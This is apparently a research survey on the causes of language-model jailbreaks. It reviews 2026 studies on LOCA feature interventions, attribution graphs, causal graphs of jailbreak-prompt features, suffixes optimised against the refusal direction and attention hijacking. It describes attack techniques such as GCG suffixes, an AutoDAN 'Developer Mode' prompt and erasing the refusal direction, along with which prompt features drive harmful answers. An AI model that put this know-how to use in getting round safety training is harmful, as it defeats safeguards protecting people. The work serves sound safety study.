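Suppose a library trains a chatbot not to reveal how novels end. A patron finds a message that gets around this rule and posts it online. The message says "I have finished the book", asks for the ending and closes with "Many thanks". Other patrons copy it. When the librarians read the logs, they find both phrases in most of the messages that got an ending and in few of the others, so both phrases pass the change test. They then send 100 messages of each kind.

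| Message | Endings revealed |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 2 |
| Request with both phrases | 80 |
| Request with "I have finished the book" | 79 |
| Request with "Many thanks" | 2 |

Removing the thanks from the full message makes almost no difference, and adding them to a plain request has no effect. The thanks correlate with success only because patrons copied them along with the claim to have finished the book. Removing that claim restores the refusal, and adding it alone to a plain request gets the patron the ending, so the claim passes both tests. The librarians then try the claim on other books to see how widely it works. If it works for romances but rarely for crime novels, the explanation covers only part of the collection.

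Reversal and production can also give different answers. If the chatbot reveals an ending only to patrons who claim to have finished the book and name a character, removing either part restores the refusal, but neither part works alone. If it reveals endings to anyone who claims either to have finished the book or to be a librarian, each claim works alone, but removing one from a message that contains both doesn't restore the refusal.

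*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) deals with a similar problem in crash tests. It defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of obstacles that still makes the system crash when the tester removes all other obstacles. A crash can have more than one such set.

Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction to their activations. Adding a large amount of this direction could therefore make a jailbroken model refuse even if the jailbreak hadn't worked by reducing it. A fairer test would restore the direction only to its level on the same request without the jailbreak, and check that a change of the same size doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests.

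### A correlation that failed the reversal test

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) gave 30 jailbreak prompts to Llama-2-7B-Chat and traced how features inside the model influenced one another. Four prompts worked, and success correlated with how much the strongest paths between features had changed (r = 0.46, p = 0.01). This is weak evidence because there were so few successes and four measures to choose from.

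The researchers then switched off the three features most closely linked to each successful attack, but all four jailbreaks still worked. The features may have accompanied the attacks' success without causing it, or the cause may have involved more than three features. Wagle and colleagues favour the second explanation.

The comparison paired each jailbreak with a harmless prompt, often on another subject, such as how to make a cake. This also made the cause hard to isolate, because a feature that differed between the two prompts could reflect the subject rather than the jailbreak.

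### How LOCA searches for the cause of one jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by pairing each jailbreak with the same harmful request in plain words. Their method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak. To keep the changes interpretable, it alters only features from a sparse autoencoder, and it works on one layer at a time:

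1. The program runs the model on the plain request, which the model refuses, and on the jailbreak, which it answers. It records the activations and the probabilities for the first token of each reply.
2. It matches every token of the jailbreak message with one from the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request to make the lengths agree. The template tokens after the message are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.
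3. For each jailbreak token and each feature, it estimates the effect of giving the feature the value it has at the matched token.
4. It makes the change that should bring the first-token probabilities closest to those of the refusal, and runs the model again.
5. It recalculates the estimates and repeats the last two steps, up to a limit of 20 changes.

LOCA measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let h be the activation of a jailbreak token, h′ the matched activation from the plain request, v the feature's direction, and g the gradient of the divergence with respect to h. The estimated effect of a change is

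(g · v) × ((h′ − h) · v)

The first factor is how fast the divergence rises as the activation moves along v, and the second is how far the change would move the activation in that direction. Suppose a feature for illegal requests has a value of 2.0 in the plain request and 0.5 in the jailbreak, and each unit of increase lowers the divergence by 0.8. Restoring the feature to 2.0 should change the divergence by −0.8 × 1.5, or −1.2. Suppose a feature for computer code has a value of 0.1 in the plain request and 1.6 in the jailbreak, and each unit of increase raises the divergence by 0.5. Restoring it to 0.1 should change the divergence by 0.5 × (−1.5), or −0.75. LOCA would restore the illegal-request feature first. It then recalculates, because the first change may already have produced most of the reduction expected from the second.

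LOCA chooses changes using estimates of their effects, without first running the model on a shortlist as GCG does. These estimates were fairly accurate on Llama, where the predicted and actual effects of 28,000 changes had a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

### How many changes it took

Kumar and Ahuja used the 10,800 jailbreak attempts from Kirch's team. They kept pairs from the test set in which the plain request had failed and the jailbreak had succeeded, according to HarmBench's judge.

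| Model | Eligible pairs | Layers where LOCA restored refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | Layer 10 | 12 |

(To save computing time, the researchers planned to test only 140 of the Gemma-3 pairs, and a figure caption puts the number of jailbreaks at 50.)

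Two earlier methods, one by Yeo et al. and one by Lee et al., usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at once. LOCA did worse on Gemma-2 when Kumar and Ahuja altered it to work in these ways, so recalculating between changes and treating tokens separately both seem to help. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt the older methods to this task, so the comparison doesn't show that those methods are poor at their original tasks.

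The counts depend on a narrow definition of refusal. LOCA is counted as successful when the first token of the new reply matches the first token of the original refusal. A refusal may begin with "I", but so may a jailbroken reply, for example when the prompt asks for a series of texts numbered in Roman numerals. The plain request and the jailbreak produced the same first word in 10.0% of pairs on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma-2. In these cases LOCA has almost nothing to correct, even though only one of the replies is a refusal.

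Kumar and Ahuja also had HarmBench's judge assess full replies to 50 Llama prompts. LOCA prevented more jailbreaks than the other methods at every layer, but only after all 20 changes. This does not show whether the first six to eight changes are enough for a complete refusal, though they often could be, because safety-trained models usually keep refusing once they start.

Matching the message tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. If each change undid something the jailbreak had done to a particular token, the choice of match should have mattered. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry a similar safety signal. Some of LOCA's changes may therefore add a general sign of harm to the jailbreak instead of reversing a specific effect.

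### Why a local explanation may not generalise

Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak of Llama, in which an AutoDAN prompt told the model that it was in "Developer Mode" and then made a harmful request. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal: strengthening a feature that is normally active after harmful requests, and weakening a feature that is active after requests for code. They infer that the prompt had hidden the harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

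At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five changes, which are much harder to interpret. They involved features for generic text, website newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature. A set of changes can therefore pass the reversal test even when people have mislabeled the features.

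The explanation might not apply to another jailbreak, even one made with the same template. A different request could activate other features, and a different sparse autoencoder would offer other features. LOCA picks the best available change at each step, so it finds a small set of changes but not necessarily the smallest. A jailbreak may also have several sufficient explanations, like the crash in the autonomous-systems example, and LOCA returns only one.

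Researchers could test generality by applying the changes found for one jailbreak to others without a new search. They could test production by making the opposite changes to the plain request and checking whether the model answers. Kumar and Ahuja's main experiments did neither, so they provide strong evidence mainly about reversal. Their case for local explanations is still reasonable, because an average over many jailbreaks could hide several causes.

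### Learning a causal graph from prompts

A different approach is to compare many prompts and look for causes in their wording. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learned a causal graph from 35,000 jailbreak attempts. An arrow from one variable to another in such a graph means that changing the first would change the second.

The researchers combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting attempts to seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. They described the prompts with 37 human-readable features. Simple rules measured features such as length, while GPT-4o judged others, such as whether the prompt had a commanding tone or gave someone an idealised character. A language model sorted the replies into five overlapping types, including harmful answers, refusals and answers with warnings. It judged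 harm by Chinese laws and values, and one reply it labelled harmful was an insult to a celebrity.

The 37 features and five reply types make 42 variables, with 1,764 possible arrows. Pan and colleagues allowed only 628. They divided the templates into three families, according to whether they disguise the text, redirect the model's task, or set up a character or scene. Within a family, arrows could run only from general features to more specific ones, and no arrow could connect two families. General properties of the prompt and the type of reply came last in the ordering. A program then adjusted the strengths of the arrows to fit the data as closely as possible without creating loops.

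The finished graph had 213 arrows. The study lists five direct causes of harmful answers, including an idealised character and the number of steps in the task. Four of the five also appear on its list for refusals. This could make sense if each feature made one outcome more likely and the other less likely, but the lists don't give the direction of the effects.

Reading the arrows as causes also requires assuming that no unmeasured factor influences both a feature and the reply. The design rules out one such factor, the difficulty of the request, because every template appeared with every request.

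The templates are a greater problem because many of the features describe them, so the 35,000 attempts contain at most 100 independent examples of those features. A skilled writer might give the model an idealised character, divide the task into steps and also use a persuasive phrase that none of the 37 features captures. If the phrase causes the jailbreak, the character and the steps will still correlate with success, and the graph could contain an arrow from each of them to harmful answers.

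The validation doesn't remove this objection. Two standard algorithms produced graphs of 174 and 381 arrows. The new graph includes every arrow in the smaller graph, and all of its own arrows appear in the larger one. But all three methods used the same data and restrictions, so a hidden common cause could have led to errors in all three graphs.

Pan and colleagues also shuffled the data to break the link between features and replies, and the number of arrows in the graph fell from 213 to 78. This shows that the original graph depended on real associations in the data. But shuffling destroys all such associations, including those that come from a common cause, so the test can't distinguish causes from correlations. The reported distance between the two graphs was 135 arrows, the same as the difference in their sizes, which implies that the original graph contained all 78 remaining arrows.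 Some of these may be genuine links between features that the shuffling left intact.

The closest thing to a production test used an attack program to strengthen the named features in failed prompts, and success rates rose. The researchers compared this with padding the prompts to a similar length, but not with strengthening features that aren't causes in the graph. A better test would use new prompts with each feature included or left out at random, so that writers' habits couldn't make the features occur together.

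### Whether suppressing refusal is enough

If lowering a model's activation along the refusal direction is enough to cause a jailbreak, a suffix that lowers it should lead to harmful answers. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) searched for such suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. Their version of GCG tried to reduce this activation, either at one layer and token or across all layers and tokens, instead of aiming for an affirmative opening. For comparison, they also erased the direction inside the model.

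| Method | Replies without a refusal phrase | Harmful replies, by Llama Guard | Harmful replies, by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction erased | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The broadest target nearly matched erasing the direction when replies were scored with the phrase list, which checks for the usual refusal phrases. But HarmBench's judge classified its replies as harmful for only 1% of the requests, so removing those phrases is not enough for a jailbreak.

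The result doesn't show that suppressing the refusal direction is insufficient, because Cakar and colleagues did not report how much each suffix suppressed it. Erasing the direction also affects the request's own tokens, which a suffix can't change. The suffixes may have left enough of the refusal signal to cause a refusal, or disrupted the model so much that it neither refused nor gave a useful answer. Measuring the remaining signal and reading the replies would help distinguish these possibilities.

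Cakar and colleagues think the success of the broadest target suggests that refusal is spread across many layers and tokens, though they note that a broader target may just be easier to optimise. The HarmBench scores give little support to either explanation, because the broadest target did slightly worse than the narrowest. The experiment used only one suffix per method, and the search was so short that ordinary GCG also failed to produce harmful answers.

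Ben-Tov and colleagues have better evidence that attention hijacking helps to produce jailbreaks. When they changed GCG to favour suffixes that drew more attention from the template tokens, the share of requests on which the average suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. The search also continued to favour an affirmative opening, so it didn't produce these jailbreaks by hijacking alone.

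### Which explanations compete

The table applies the four tests to the main explanations. The first three concern training, and the others concern what happens inside the model.

| Explanation | Change | Reversal | Production | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Nobody measured the conflict before the attack | Reversing rules about wording stopped the attack, but also encouraged refusals | Forbidding typical refusal wording worked on some requests | GPT-4 and Claude, with 32 requests |
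| Mismatched generalization | Attacks use unusual forms, but the training data are mostly secret | Training with an extra space cut that attack from 99% to 23% | No direct test | One kind of input on one model for the reversal |
| Shallow safety training | Training mainly changed the first few tokens | Deeper training halved GCG's success on one set of requests | Supplying five harmful tokens worked on 42.1% of requests | Depth varies with the training method |
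| Lower refusal direction | Seen with suffixes on several small models | Nobody restored the normal level under a suffix | Erasing it worked, but suffixes aimed at it mostly failed | Erasing it worked on 13 models, but less well on some newer ones |
| Attention hijacking | Stronger in more universal suffixes | Weakening the strongest contributions cut success from 60% to 9–24% | Copying attention's output made most failed prompts work | GCG suffixes on three small models |
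| LOCA's sets of features | Part of the search | Restored the first token of a refusal | No direct test | Four models, but each set explains one jailbreak |

The training accounts mostly explain why a weakness exists, and the internal accounts mostly explain how a message exploits it, so both can be true. In the library, the chatbot may have a weakness because its training included no patrons who claimed to have finished the book. When a patron makes that claim, an internal signal for spoilers may fall. Similarly, gaps in safety training could leave a model open to suffixes that work by hijacking attention.

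Hijacking and the refusal direction could also be two steps in one process, but neither Ben-Tov and colleagues nor Arditi and colleagues showed by intervention that the first step causes the second.

Some explanations of jailbreaks conflict. In a particular jailbreak, the model either fails to represent the harm or represents it and still answers. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can both contribute to one failure, but they imply that different changes to training would do most to prevent it.

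The claim that all jailbreaks work by lowering activation along one refusal direction also conflicts with the claim that different jailbreaks use different mechanisms. LOCA's results are compatible with both, because changes to different features in the early layers could all lower it in later layers. Researchers could test this by restoring only the activation along the refusal direction to its level on the plain request, across many kinds of jailbreak. If the model then refused in nearly every case, LOCA's features would be separate routes to a shared mechanism. If it refused for suffixes but not for persuasion or role-play, that direction alone could not explain them all.
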